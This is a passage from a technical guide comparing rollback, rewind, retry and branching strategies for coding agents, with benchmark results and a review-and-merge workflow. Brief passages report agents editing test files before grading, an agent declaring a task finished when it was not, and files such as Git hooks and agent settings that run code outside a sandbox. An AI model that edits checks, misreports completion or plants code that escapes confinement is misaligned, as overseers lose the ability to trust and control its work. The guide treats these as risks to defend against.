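| Continuing | 62.2% | 33.7% | 78.7% |
| Restarting with notes | 78.0% | 43.1% | 70.8% |
| Continuing with safety review | 34.1% | 36.2% | not tested |
| AgentRewind | 87.8% | 51.2% | 83.1% |

With GPT-5.4 on MettleBench, AgentRewind scored 25.6 points higher than continuing and 9.8 points higher than restarting with notes, the best alternative. With GPT-5.4 mini, its 8.1-point lead over restarting wasn't statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. On Terminal-Bench, AgentRewind completed four more of the 89 tasks than continuing did, which is encouraging but too small a difference to be conclusive.

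Some of AgentRewind's lead over restarting may come from better notes. The agent wrote its own notes for AgentRewind and could explain which assumption had failed, whereas a program assembled the restart notes from the verifier's output. No test used the same kind of note for both strategies.

AgentRewind helped more on longer tasks. The researchers divided the tasks into three groups by how many model and tool calls they took when the agent simply continued. Its lead over the best alternative was modest in the shortest group and much larger in the other two.

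The verifier's feedback makes all these figures higher than a team should expect in ordinary work. Every strategy received it, so the comparison is fair in that respect. But the agent learned from it that something was wrong and roughly what, which made it much easier to decide when to stop. The web shop's agent can run the shop's tests, but it won't get feedback on requirements that the tests don't cover.

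The study also set no limit on tokens, steps, time or rewinds, and it doesn't compare the strategies at the same token usage. A limit can change the outcome. In *Returning to Development States*, Graviet and Shah (2026) gave two methods the same number of tokens. Fresh agents that returned to snapshots without the earlier conversation succeeded in 6 of 25 attempts, compared with 17 for independent retries.

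#### A wrong setting in Astropy

One MettleBench task shows how the strategies can lead to different results. The agent, running on GPT-5.4 mini, had to repair Astropy, a Python library for astronomy, and then produce a catalogue of FITS files, which astronomers use to store images. Six of the files were deliberately damaged to test that the library rejects bad input, and the agent had to leave them unchanged.

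When the agent continued after failures, the run went like this:

1. The agent repaired the library correctly.
2. It ran the catalogue program with the wrong mode setting.
3. The program reached the six damaged files, couldn't read them, and "fixed" them by writing valid images over the originals.
4. The agent later made new damaged files. The library rejected them as it should, but their contents didn't match the originals, which no longer existed in the workspace.
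5. The run ended with 9 of 10 requirements met.

Each restart restored the original six files but also discarded the finished repairs. The agent restarted 26 times. Some attempts damaged the test files again, and others left out a changelog entry or part of the records. The last attempt met 8 of 10 requirements.

With AgentRewind, the agent made the same mistake with the setting and also met 8 of the 10 requirements. It then returned to the snapshot from just before it had run the catalogue program, which restored the original files and kept the repaired library. Its note recorded what the wrong setting had done. The agent ran the program again with the right setting, finished the remaining records and met all 10 requirements.

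The continuing agent had a command line, so it could have copied the six files before running an unfamiliar program on them, as a person might have. AgentRewind's advantage here was that it saved the files without anyone having to foresee the danger.

#### Restoring only part of the state

Zhuang and colleagues also removed one part of AgentRewind at a time, using GPT-5.4 on MettleBench:

| Version | Tasks completed |
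|---|---|
| Full AgentRewind | 87.8% |
| Files not restored | 43.9% |
| Conversation not restored | 65.9% |
| No notes | 51.2% |
| No rewinding at all | 62.2% |

Two of the three partial versions did worse than an agent that couldn't rewind at all. If the files aren't restored, the agent continues as if it were back before its mistake, but the damage is still there. In the Astropy case, it would run the catalogue program with the right setting on six files it had already overwritten. This is strong evidence that restoring only part of the relevant state can be worse than not rewinding.

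The version without notes may look worse than it would in practice. The researchers set the models to choose their words without randomness, so an agent that sees the same text again will tend to make the same decision. The drop in performance might be smaller in a product that allows more variation.

In a separate test, the researchers took 50 runs that had ended after five identical failures. They made two exact copies of each final state and told the agents in both to try a different approach, but only one agent in each pair could rewind. Agents that could rewind completed 30 percent of the tasks, compared with 8 percent for those that could only continue. Both agents started with the same damage, so the comparison isolates the effect of rewinding on a stuck run. The result overstates the benefit for tasks in general, because the researchers had picked runs in which continuing had already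 failed. They also didn't test restarting, which had been the stronger alternative to rewinding.

### Rollback-Induced Reflection

Rollback-Induced Reflection, the method in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, gives most rollback decisions to a reviewer, which is a second call to the same model as the acting agent. The agent can request a rollback, but the reviewer approves or rejects it. The reviewer also inspects the run every four to eight steps, or sooner if its last inspection raised doubts.

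If the reviewer approves a rollback, another call finds the range of steps that probably contains the cause. A further call then chooses the latest snapshot in that range without the obstacle. The agent keeps a memory of the goal, facts about its surroundings, the results of earlier attempts, and the reason the last one failed. The memory leaves out the agent's current position and possessions because the rollback has changed them.

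The researchers tested the method with three models on three benchmarks. ALFWorld is a text game of household chores, ScienceWorld is a text game of simple science experiments, and GAIA is a set of research questions that require searching the web and working with files. Averaged over the benchmarks, the method completed 47.00 percent of tasks with Qwen3-14B, 69.43 percent with DeepSeek-V3 and 76.54 percent with Qwen3.8-27B. These averages were 3.09, 6.57 and 3.04 points higher than those of the best competing method for each model. In an additional comparison that included a stronger method, which combined rollback with written reflections, the lead with Qwen3.8-27B fell to 1.75 points.

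The ScienceWorld results separate the effect of going back from the effect of remembering:

| Version | Qwen3-14B | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recovery method | 31.37% | 67.89% | 70.11% |
| Rollback only | 35.42% | 69.37% | 74.17% |
| Reflection only | 33.95% | 70.48% | 75.64% |
| Both | 36.67% | 76.75% | 79.70% |

With DeepSeek-V3, rollback alone added 1.48 points and reflection alone added 2.59, but the two together added 8.86, which suggests that each makes the other more useful. The other models give less support to this idea, since the combined gain exactly equaled the sum of the separate gains on Qwen3.8-27B and was smaller than the sum on Qwen3-14B. Using both was still best every time. ScienceWorld had 271 tasks, so a gap of 1.48 points is about four tasks.

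The choice of snapshot made a large difference on Qwen3.8-27B. An agent that reflected but never rolled back completed 75.64 percent of the tasks. The rate fell to 71.59 percent when the agent also returned to the beginning whenever the reviewer approved a rollback, and to 71.96 percent when a single call chose the snapshot. Only the two-stage choice beat reflection alone. On the weaker Qwen3-14B, all three kinds of rollback slightly beat reflection alone.

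The method's test limited the agent's steps, so it was stricter than AgentRewind's in that respect. However, the method also made calls that a plain agent doesn't, to review, choose snapshots and write notes. These averaged 9.85 per task with DeepSeek-V3 on ScienceWorld.

#### When the lesson is wrong

If a note survives every rollback, so do any errors in it. In one ALFWorld run, the agent had to put a clean cloth on a countertop. It picked up a hand towel first, and because an agent can hold only one thing in this game, its attempt to pick up the cloth failed with the message "Nothing happens." The reviewer wrongly concluded that the agent couldn't interact with the cloth, and this conclusion went into the memory.

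The first three rollbacks left the agent still holding the towel. The fourth went back to the start, when its hand was empty, so it could have picked up the cloth. But the memory still listed the cloth as unusable, and the agent picked up the towel again. It rolled back nine times and failed when it ran out of steps.

The prompt for writing these notes requires every cause of failure to include the conditions at the time, so that "I couldn't take the cloth while holding the towel" doesn't turn into "the cloth can't be taken". In this run, the reviewer didn't notice that the agent's hand was full, so it couldn't name the condition that mattered. A team that uses such notes should let the agent retest an old lesson if nothing else works.

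### An older method that often did worse than no rollback

In GA-Rollback, a second model call checks the agent's actions and triggers a rollback when it finds a mistake. *Generator-Assistant Stepwise Rollback Framework for Large Language Model Agent* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested the method on small models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. Averaged over three benchmarks, it beat the best agent without a recovery method by about 5 points. Adding it to agents that write out their reasoning before each action raised the average by at most one point.

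*Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* tested GA-Rollback again, on other models and mostly other tasks. Each cell gives the completion rate with no recovery method, followed by the rate with GA-Rollback:

| Model | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 67.16% → 77.61% | 31.37% → 26.94% | 19.08% → 18.42% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 85.82% → 62.69% | 67.89% → 53.51% | 34.87% → 26.97% |
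| Qwen3.8-27B | 96.27% → 89.55% | 70.11% → 72.32% | 49.34% → 48.03% |

Agents using GA-Rollback scored lower than agents with no recovery method in seven of the nine cases. Some of the differences are small, but with DeepSeek-V3 the agents using GA-Rollback scored 8 to 23 points lower. The developers of a competing method ran the test, and they say they followed the published settings.

Frequent and short rollbacks may be part of the reason. On ScienceWorld, GA-Rollback went back about three times per task, compared with about once for Rollback-Induced Reflection. GA-Rollback could also go back only four steps at a time. In the terminal runs that Zhao and colleagues studied, the first visible sign of the decisive error typically came around nine steps after it, so a four-step rollback would often stop short of the cause. Li and colleagues themselves found that choosing the right step to return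 to was difficult in longer tasks.

### What a rollback leaves unchanged

Neither AgentRewind nor Rollback-Induced Reflection can undo outside effects. AgentRewind restores only files in the workspace folder, so it does not restore running programs or databases elsewhere. Within that folder, it skips some things, including the top folder's Git history and `.env` files, where many projects keep passwords and settings.

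Rollback-Induced Reflection restores the two text games by resetting them and repeating the earlier actions. That is harmless in a game, but in the web shop it would resend every earlier test payment. AgentRewind avoids this by reading the old results from its log.

For the web shop's dropped column, AgentRewind alone would make things worse. The column was in the database clone, outside the project folder, so the agent would return to a conversation from before the migration and find a database without the column. The same kind of mismatch lowered AgentRewind's completion rate to 43.9 percent.

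The team therefore has to save the database together with the files. With PostgreSQL, the harness can disconnect the test server and make a second clone before the migration starts. If the migration goes wrong, the harness restores the files and the conversation to the moment it made that clone, and connects the agent to the clone.

The harness should also keep its own list of every request to an outside service and add that list to the agent's note after a rollback, so that the agent doesn't repeat a payment that is missing from the restored conversation.

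## Spending a budget on several attempts

A rollback repairs one attempt. The web shop's team could also pay for several attempts at the payment upgrade and keep one that works. It can arrange them in three ways:

- **Parallel attempts.** Several agents start from the original state at the same time, each in its own workspace. The team keeps one result whole, since merging parts of several is a separate and harder job.
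- **Independent retry.** One agent works until it succeeds or gives up, and then a fresh one starts over.
- **Branching from a midpoint.** The harness saves a snapshot partway through an attempt, and later attempts start there, so the team doesn't pay for the first half again.

Parallel attempts finish sooner than retries run one after another, but retries can stop at the first success. Branching from the midpoint of an attempt saves the most work if the work up to that point is good; otherwise, it is the most wasteful of the three.

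### What repetition can add

If every attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts don't influence each other, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt succeeds with probability 0.4, three independent attempts all fail with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216, so at least one succeeds 78.4 percent of the time. Running them one at a time and stopping at the first success takes 1 + 0.6 + 0.36 = 1.96 attempts on average, while running them in parallel always takes three.

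This calculation doesn't hold when an agent keeps failing the same tasks. Suppose p is 0.8 for half of the tasks and 0 for the other half. A single attempt still succeeds 40 percent of the time. But three attempts solve 99.2 percent of the first half and none of the second, or 49.6 percent overall, and even a hundred attempts can't solve more than 50 percent.

Real agents fall between these two cases. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SPROUT*, gave five models four fresh attempts at each of 113 long programming tasks from a benchmark called DeepSWE. The middle column applies the formula to each model's average success rate:

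| Model | One attempt | Four attempts, by the formula | Four attempts, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 72.3% | 99.4% | 92.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 57.5% | 96.7% | 82.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 46.9% | 92.0% | 78.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 42.5% | 89.1% | 68.1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.2% | 84.4% | 71.7% |

Repetition helped every model a lot, but always less than the formula predicts.

The AgentRewind experiments show the same pattern. Zhuang and colleagues ran each combination of task, model and strategy three times, and in 490 of 656 combinations all three runs ended the same way. If every run had a 50% chance of success, all three would agree in only about a quarter of combinations. Their models chose words without randomness, which probably made the runs more alike than usual.

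Switching to a different model may therefore help more than giving the same model another attempt. Without any rewinding, the models could between them complete at least 70 of the 82 tasks in that benchmark, but the best single model completed only about 60.

### Somebody has to pick the winner

The formula gives the chance that a successful attempt exists. The team benefits only if somebody can tell which attempt it is.

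*CodeMonkeys* (Ehrlich, Brown and colleagues, 2025) measured the size of this loss on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real GitHub bug reports with hidden tests for each fix. Its system, running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote ten candidate fixes for every bug, each with its own test script, and revised both for up to eight rounds. At least one of the ten fixes was right for 69.8 percent of the bugs, but picking one at random would have solved only 45.8 percent.

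To choose better, the system ran all ten test scripts on all ten fixes and kept the three that passed the most. The model then wrote new tests to tell those three apart and picked one. This raised the final score to 57.4 percent, about halfway between the scores for random and perfect choice. The whole run cost about $2,300, and the selection step accounted for less than 6 percent of that.

Ehrlich and colleagues also pooled the final fixes from CodeMonkeys and four competitors. At least one of the five fixes was right for 80.8 percent of the bugs, more than CodeMonkeys achieved with ten attempts of its own. This again suggests that varied attempts help more than repeated ones. The selection step chose a correct fix from the pool for 66.2 percent of the bugs, compared with 62.8 percent for the best competitor alone.

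Newer models still have trouble judging their own work. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, gave three models five parallel attempts at each task in Terminal-Bench 2.1. A single attempt succeeded about 68 percent of the time. Using the benchmark's own tests to choose the best attempt raised the average to 82.0 percent, but letting each model choose raised it to only 72.3 percent. Most of the benefit of five attempts was lost because the models couldn't reliably recognise a successful one.

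### Attempts that learn from earlier ones

Parallel attempts can't learn from each other's mistakes. An alternative is sequential refinement, in which each new attempt gets a summary of the previous one. Wang and colleagues compared the two with five attempts each:

| | Parallel attempts | Sequential refinement |
|---|---|---|
| No test results available | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Test results available, solved within five attempts | 82.0% | 87.1% |

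The summary hardly improved on a single attempt without test results, but helped more than a fresh start when test results were available. On a stricter measure that scores one answer per task, parallel attempts still did better even with test results, scoring 82.0 percent against 76.9 percent. The study matched the number of attempts rather than the number of tokens.

Earlier attempts can hurt later ones when the model imitates them. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested several explanations for why parallel attempts do better than sequential ones on mathematics and coding questions. The most important was that models working in sequence explore fewer solutions because they copy patterns from their earlier answers.

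This doesn't always hold, though. In *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026), a model trained for programming contests did better at every token budget when it repeatedly checked and refined its answer than when it produced answers in parallel. At 160,000 tokens, accuracy was about 49 percent with refining and 45 percent with parallel answers. Combining the two methods worked best, though parallel answers took less time.

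Agents can also share information while they work. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used 100 agents on 12 long tasks, such as formal proofs and fast code for graphics chips. Ten teams of ten cooperating agents beat 100 separate agents on 10 of the 12 tasks. They also beat a single team of 100 on all four tasks where the researchers tried one. Separate agents produce many results of low average quality, while one big team produces a good result but makes only one attempt. A program scored every result, so the best team was easy to find.

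### SWE-Search, an early use of branching

Game-playing programs have long used branching to search a tree of possible positions. *SWE-Search* (Antoniades, Örwall and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to bug fixing. Its system saved the code in Git as it changed. A second call to the model scored each new state from −100 to 100 and explained the score. A formula chose which state to continue from, favouring high scores and states the system had rarely tried. At the end, several copies of the model debated up to five finished fixes and picked one.

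On 300 bug reports, the search raised the completion rate by a relative 23 percent on average across five models, or about 5 percentage points. With GPT-4o, for example, the rate rose from 25.7 to 31.0 percent.

The search also used far more computation. The GPT-4o run cost $576, compared with $41 for a plain agent, and on the other four models the search cost about five times as much as a plain agent. For those four, an appendix compares the search with five plain attempts, counting a bug as solved if any of the five answers was right. The search's lead in that comparison ranged from 5.3 points with GPT-4o mini to 0.6 points with Llama 3.1. A good part of the headline gain therefore came from spending more.

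### The Daytona study

In October 2026, Graviet and Shah compared branching with independent retry at equal token budgets. They picked five Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks of medium difficulty for Claude Haiku 4.5, an inexpensive model, and fixed the tasks and the procedure before looking at the final results. Each method had five runs per task, each with a different random seed and a budget of one million tokens.

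Retry used the tokens for three fresh attempts. Branching used them for one first attempt and up to two more, each starting from a snapshot of the first agent's whole machine. A program ranked the snapshots by simple signs of activity, such as file edits and test runs. Each new agent started without the earlier conversation.

| Task | Solved with retry | Solved with branching |
|---|---|---|
| `git-multibranch` | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
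| `extract-elf` | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| `custom-memory-heap-crash` | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| `code-from-image` | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| `large-scale-text-editing` | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Total | 17 of 25 | 6 of 25 |

Graviet and Shah had expected branching to win. They identified four reasons why it lost.

The first agent and its successors shared one budget. A weak first attempt left only weak snapshots, and the later agents often ran out of tokens before finishing a repair.

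Snapshots also preserve mistakes. When one contained a plausible but wrong solution, the next agent tended to edit around it instead of starting over.

The new agent inherited the machine but had to work out again how the project was organised, how to run the tests and what the previous agent had been trying to do. In one run, such an agent used about 190,000 tokens over 26 steps, while a successful fresh attempt used about 90,000 tokens over 11 steps.

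Finally, the signals for choosing a snapshot were poor. An agent can edit files without making progress, and an early version of the ranking even treated installing a package, or an agent's claim to have finished, as strong evidence that a state was worth keeping.

The divided budget seems to have mattered a lot. Four of branching's six successes came from a later agent that rescued a failed first attempt, so only two of the 25 first attempts succeeded by themselves. If first attempts had succeeded as often as attempts in the retry group, about eight should have succeeded. Much of the gap seems to have appeared before any agent returned to a snapshot.

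Branching from the midpoint rescued some failed attempts when the midpoint was useful. In a follow-up on `extract-elf`, branching recovered 67 percent of failed first attempts, while retry had an overall success rate of 38 percent. On `regex-log`, branching recovered only 13 percent of failed first attempts.

The 25 runs per method cover only five tasks. Retry won on all five, which would happen about once in 32 times if either method were equally likely to win each task. But the researchers chose the tasks for their difficulty and tested only one model, so other tasks or models could show a much narrower gap. Graviet works at Daytona, which sells the snapshots, and the main result is more believable because it goes against the company's commercial interest.

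#### When the progress is in a database

Graviet and Shah then built a task in which an agent repairs a warehouse service in stages. Part of the progress is in a database outside the Git project, and the verifier requires that database. They froze the machine partway through and gave new agents 200,000 tokens to finish from three different starting points:

| Starting point | Solved |
|---|---|
| The original state | 0 of 5 |
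| The original state plus the saved code changes from Git | 0 of 5 |
| The full snapshot | 4 of 5 |

The successful agents needed only 21,000 to 41,000 tokens. In the one failure with a full snapshot, the agent had the database but started the server and declared the task finished without applying the remaining migration.

This test shows that a snapshot can save work that Git would lose. It doesn't show that branching is better for database tasks in general, because the researchers designed the task around the missing database and chose a good snapshot themselves. An agent that started over also had to do the whole job with a budget meant only for the work left after the snapshot.

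When the work consists of files, saving less than a full snapshot may even be better. On `extract-elf`, agents that started from saved code changes or repeated commands succeeded with all four seeds tested, while agents that started from full snapshots often ran out of tokens.

### Newer branching systems

Two other systems from 2026 keep the conversation when they branch, and both did better than fresh attempts.

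*SWE-Replay* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) made ten attempts at each bug report. The first started from scratch, and each of the other nine had an even chance of starting from scratch or branching from a step in an earlier attempt. When choosing where to branch, the system ignored attempts that had broken existing tests. It preferred steps where the agent had opened rarely visited files, and then steps with more paragraphs of reasoning, on the theory that longer reasoning marked a real decision.

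On SWE-bench Verified, this cost 11 to 17 percent less than ten fresh attempts and solved 0.2 to 2.2 percentage points more of the tasks, depending on the model and harness. On a set of bugs in several programming languages, it solved 38 percent of them instead of 31 percent and cost 9 percent less. Most of the gains in completion were too small to mean much, but the savings were consistent.

Ding and Zhang also had a language model judge every step to choose the branching points. This method solved 54 percent of a 50-task sample, compared with 56 percent for random choice and 60 percent for their own rule, and more than doubled the total cost. The sample shows no benefit from using the model, though the ranking is uncertain because each task is worth 2 percentage points.

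SPROUT uses much more information to choose. After every turn, it saves the full disk and the matching conversation. If an attempt fails, it continues like this:

1. The model reads the failed attempt together with the verifier's diagnostics, such as which tests failed.
2. It lists the snapshots from which a repair looks possible.
3. A second call to the same model picks up to four of them and writes the first step of each new attempt.
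4. The agent continues from there without further help.
5. If all four fail, the system studies those failures too and tries up to three more branches.

On DeepSWE, this beat four fresh attempts by 3.5 to 17.7 points with all five models, and used 32 to 52 percent as many tokens.

The diagnostics and the written first step account for most of the gain. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 85.8 percent of the tasks with the full method, 49.6 percent without the written first step, and 53.1 percent when it was told only that an attempt had failed, but not why. Both reduced versions completed fewer tasks than four fresh attempts (68.1 percent), but they also used far fewer tokens.

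Liu and colleagues note that their results apply only where diagnostic feedback is available. The fresh attempts ran without the diagnostics, so the comparison measures the combined effect of branching and better information. A fairer test would give the same diagnostics to an agent that starts from scratch.

The order of the branches made a difference too. With a maximum of eight branches per task, GPT-5.6 Luna did better when it could study one failure before trying the next:

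| Arrangement | Tasks completed | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| One round of eight | 76.1% | 745 million |
| Two rounds of four | 85.8% | 674 million |
| Four rounds of two | 89.4% | 567 million |
| Eight rounds of one | 91.2% | 526 million |

Even 32 branches in a single round reached only 77.9 percent. A team with good test output should therefore prefer a few branches one after another to many at once, unless it is short of time.

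DAPLab reports an even larger advantage for its own tool, Waypoint. On Terminal-Bench, 20 fresh runs per task reached a completion rate of just under 30 percent after more than two hours. Tree search with Waypoint reached that rate in under ten minutes and then exceeded it. The same search with Docker, which saves only files, did about as well as the fresh runs. DAPLab compared the methods by time rather than tokens, so the results can't show which method makes better use of a fixed token budget.

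### Why rewinding can win where branching lost

AgentRewind did better than restarting, while the Daytona agents did much worse than fresh ones. Both methods return to a saved state, but the studies differ in what the agent remembered, what it learned from the checker and how much it could spend:

| Study | Conversation kept | Feedback from the checker | Budget | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graviet and Shah | No | None during the search | Equal tokens | Retry far ahead |
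| Ding and Zhang | Yes | Existing tests, used only to discard bad attempts | Ten attempts each | Branching slightly ahead and cheaper |
| Liu and colleagues | Yes | Detailed, for branching only | Branching used fewer tokens | Branching ahead |
| Zhuang and colleagues | Yes, with notes | First unmet requirement, for both methods | No limit | Rewinding ahead |

Keeping the earlier conversation addresses the Daytona agents' lack of understanding, because an agent that remembers how it installed the packages and why it edited a file doesn't have to investigate its own work. The notes also help with sticky wrong states, because they record which assumption failed. When Zhuang and colleagues removed the notes, AgentRewind did worse than an agent that simply continued. They didn't test a version without the earlier conversation.

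Checker feedback helps with choosing which snapshot to restore. An agent that learns which requirement failed can look for the step that broke it, whereas the Daytona program could only count edits and tests. SPROUT's large drop without diagnostics suggests that this feedback matters at least as much as snapshot quality. Fast tools such as DeltaBox can restore any state in milliseconds, but they don't help the harness decide which one to restore.

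The budget also changes the result. Without a limit, an agent that returns to a bad snapshot can notice the mistake and try another. With a million tokens in total, one bad choice may use up the tokens a fresh attempt would have needed. SPROUT shows that branching can save tokens, so a tight budget doesn't rule it out.

None of these studies varied the three factors separately. The most informative experiment would repeat the Daytona comparison with the conversation restored and the same test output for both methods.

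For the web shop, the team could start with two fresh attempts by different models, each with its own file layer and database clone. If an agent misunderstands the payment library early on, starting over loses little work and avoids building on the mistake. If an agent instead spends an hour migrating the 40 GB clone correctly and then breaks the refund code, the harness should return to the snapshot from just after the migration, restore the conversation and show the agent the failing refund test. If that attempt also fails, the next one should start from scratch, since the snapshot may already contain the mistake.

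## Checking the result and keeping or discarding it

One of the web shop's agents reports that the payment upgrade is finished. Nothing has reached the original yet, so the team can still reject all or part of the work. It should go through these steps in order:

1. Freeze the workspace by stopping the agent and every program it started, then save a snapshot. Otherwise a background job could change a file after somebody has approved it.
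2. List every change, including new files and files that Git ignores.
3. Make a clean copy of the current original, apply only the changes worth keeping, and run the tests there.
4. Have a person review those changes, starting with files that can run code later.
5. Apply the changes to the original, after checking that it still matches the version used in step 3.
6. Delete the workspace and cancel its credentials.

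A team that rejects the work can skip to step 6, but it should first check for effects outside the workspace that need a refund or an apology.

### Listing every change

The usual command for comparing versions, `git diff`, shows edits line by line, but only in files that Git already tracks. `git status --ignored` also lists the names of new and ignored files. Neither command covers anything outside the project folder.

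Docker has a command that lists every file added, changed or deleted since a container was created. The list can contain a lot of clutter. In Docker's own example, a container running a web server, all 19 entries are devices, logs, temporary folders and similar files. The shop's team needs this list to check the system files, the contents of the copy-on-write layer to check the project folder, and a separate comparison to check the database.

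A line-by-line comparison of the source files would miss several kinds of change:

- **Database changes.** The agent may have corrected a few bad rows by hand to make its migration run. The script then works in its clone and fails on the live table.
- **Installed packages.** Most teams have Git ignore the package folder. If the agent fixed a bug by editing the installed payment library, the tests pass in its workspace and fail everywhere else.
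- **Permissions.** Git records whether a file can run as a program, but not who may read it. If the agent made the password file readable by every user of the machine, the comparison shows nothing.

The clean copy in step 3 exposes the first two problems because it has freshly installed packages and a new database clone. A team that plans to keep the files themselves, rather than a Git commit, has to check the permissions directly.

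The clean copy should also use the team's own tests. In *Passes Alone, Fails Together*, agents sometimes edited test files, and Xia, Wu and Park (2026) discarded those edits before grading. A payment upgrade may need new tests, so a person should read the agent's test edits separately.

### Files that run code later

Some files do nothing until a developer saves a version, builds the project or opens it in an editor. Their code then runs outside the agent's confinement, often with all of the developer's rights. Docker lists the main ones:

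| File | When its code can run | Visible in `git diff` |
|---|---|---|
| Git hooks, in `.git/hooks/` | When someone commits, pushes or uses certain other Git commands | Never |
| Instructions for the automatic test service, such as `.github/workflows/` | After a push | If Git tracks the file |
| Build files, such as `Makefile` and the scripts in `package.json` | During a build or installation | If Git tracks the file |
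| Editor tasks, such as `.vscode/tasks.json` | When someone opens the project | If Git tracks the file |
| Settings for AI agents, such as `.claude/settings.json` | Automatically, for example when the agent starts | If Git tracks the file |

An agent can cause damage this way without bad intentions. For example, it might add a line to `package.json` that empties the payments table before every test run, which is sensible in a database clone. But if the team keeps the line and a developer runs the tests with the live database address in the settings file, the tests will delete the shop's payment records.

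Docker recommends treating these files like a contribution from someone untrusted. Its clone mode keeps the agent's hooks off the user's machine, because the user fetches only commits, which don't include hooks. The other files in the table can still arrive in a commit.

The review should also come before the push. In Turso's suggested workflow for AgentFS, the agent pushes its own branch, and a person then opens a pull request. If the agent has changed the instructions for the test service, the service may run them as soon as the agent pushes, before anybody has read them.

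Docker also warns that programs in its local sandboxes can put text on the user's clipboard, so a user who has run untrusted code should check the clipboard before pasting into a command line.

### Ways to keep the result

| Way | What it keeps | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Patch (a text file of line-by-line edits) | The edits the team selects | It may not apply if nearby lines have changed |
| Git merge | Everything committed on the agent's branch | The merged code may be wrong even without a conflict |
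| Whole-layer commit | Every file changed in the layer | It also keeps logs, settings and passwords |
| Database migration | The instructions for changing the database | The live rows may differ from the rows the agent tested |

A patch suits the web shop's code because the team can leave out the edited settings file. A merge is more convenient when the agent has committed only what the team wants. To merge, Git compares both versions with their last common version, combines edits to different places, and reports a conflict if both sides changed the same lines.

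A whole-layer commit suits work that produces installed programs. Docker's commit command pauses the container while it saves the files, which makes corrupted data less likely, but it leaves out mounted volumes. The shop's project folder is mounted into each container, so the saved image would contain the agent's system packages but not its code. Adding the installation commands to the image's build file is usually better, because the team can then read and repeat them.

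### Results that pass alone and fail together

Two agents can each make a correct change that fails when the changes are combined. In an example from Xia and colleagues, both agents start from a service that reads and writes prices directly in a database. The first agent adds a cache, which keeps recent prices in memory, and changes the update function to clear the old price from the cache. The second agent can't see this work, so it adds a function that updates many prices at once in the database without clearing the cache.

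Git merges the two changes without a conflict. The merged service then fails like this:

1. A customer looks up an item that costs $100, and the service stores that price in the cache.
2. The shop uses the new function to lower the price to $80 in the database.
3. The next customer still sees $100, because nothing has cleared the cache.

*AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (Xu, Subramanian and Karthik, 2026) distinguishes three layers of conflict. A textual conflict is the least dangerous, because Git stops and marks the lines. In a build conflict, the merged program fails to compile, for instance because one agent added a required argument to a function and another agent's code still calls the function without it. The price example is a semantic conflict, in which the program compiles and runs but does the wrong thing.

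In languages that don't check function calls before the program runs, a build conflict also stays hidden until a test runs the affected code. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) describes a case in which one agent's code passed an argument that another agent's module didn't accept. The call made 34 tests fail until a third agent fixed the module.

To find such failures, the team should run the same full set of tests on each change alone and then on both together. Xia and colleagues at first ran only each agent's own tests on its separate patch, but ran both agents' tests on the merged code. This was a mistake because if one patch broke the other agent's test by itself, the failure appeared only after the merge and looked like a conflict between the two patches.

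### How often agents' changes collide

Ogenrwot and Businge (2026), in *AgenticFlict*, simulated merging 107,026 pull requests by coding agents and found that 27.67 percent had textual conflicts with the project they were meant for. The rate was about 10 percent for changes of around 2 lines and nearly 30 percent for changes of around 25 lines, then levelled off at 32 to 33 percent for larger changes. It also varied by product, from about 15 percent for GitHub Copilot to 32 percent for OpenAI Codex, but the study didn't give the products the same tasks.

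The sample contains only unmerged pull requests, a small minority of the roughly 930,000 in the source data. Since a conflict makes a merge less likely, the conflict rate for all agent work is probably lower.

To study conflicts between agents, Xu and colleagues merged pairs of pull requests that were open in the same project at the same time, using one pair per project. They could test 716 of the 747 pairs. The conflict rate was 19.8 percent for the 601 pairs from the same product and 41.7 percent for the 115 pairs from different products. The pull requests date from December 2024 to July 2025.

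The higher conflict rate for different products doesn't show that mixing them causes the conflicts. People who use two products in one project may be giving both the same job, and nobody would want to merge both results.

Some conflicts also aren't caused by what the agents wrote. *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (2026) examined 79 pairs that conflicted although their edits didn't overlap. The researchers could rebuild 48 of them from a common starting version, and all 48 then merged cleanly. Updating both branches before merging may therefore remove some conflicts.

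Much less is known about how often a clean merge breaks the program. Xia and colleagues had agents redo 417 pairs of tasks from the history of Django, a Python web framework. In 834 runs, only one merge caused a new test failure. But human developers had already reviewed and merged the original versions of these changes, so the pairs were probably compatible.

The researchers then built harder cases around 12 of Django's helper functions. A script renamed a function, added a required argument or changed what it returned, while an agent wrote code that used the old version. The combined code failed in 105 of 108 runs. This shows that agents don't avoid the problem by luck, but the researchers designed the tasks to produce it. The true failure rate for unreviewed agent work is unknown.

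Letting agents talk to each other may not help them complete more tasks. In *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), two agents built related features in separate containers and could exchange messages. Across 652 tasks, agents based on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25 percent of the time, roughly half the rate of one agent that built both features. Messages reduced textual conflicts but didn't raise the success rate. These are 2025 models, and the tasks deliberately involved overlapping code, so the result is mainly a reason to give closely related features to one agent.

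Accurate information helps more. When Xia and colleagues gave the agent a message describing the finished version of the other change, it succeeded in 89 of the 108 constructed runs. A program wrote these messages from the known change, but an agent still working on a change might describe it badly.

### First commit wins

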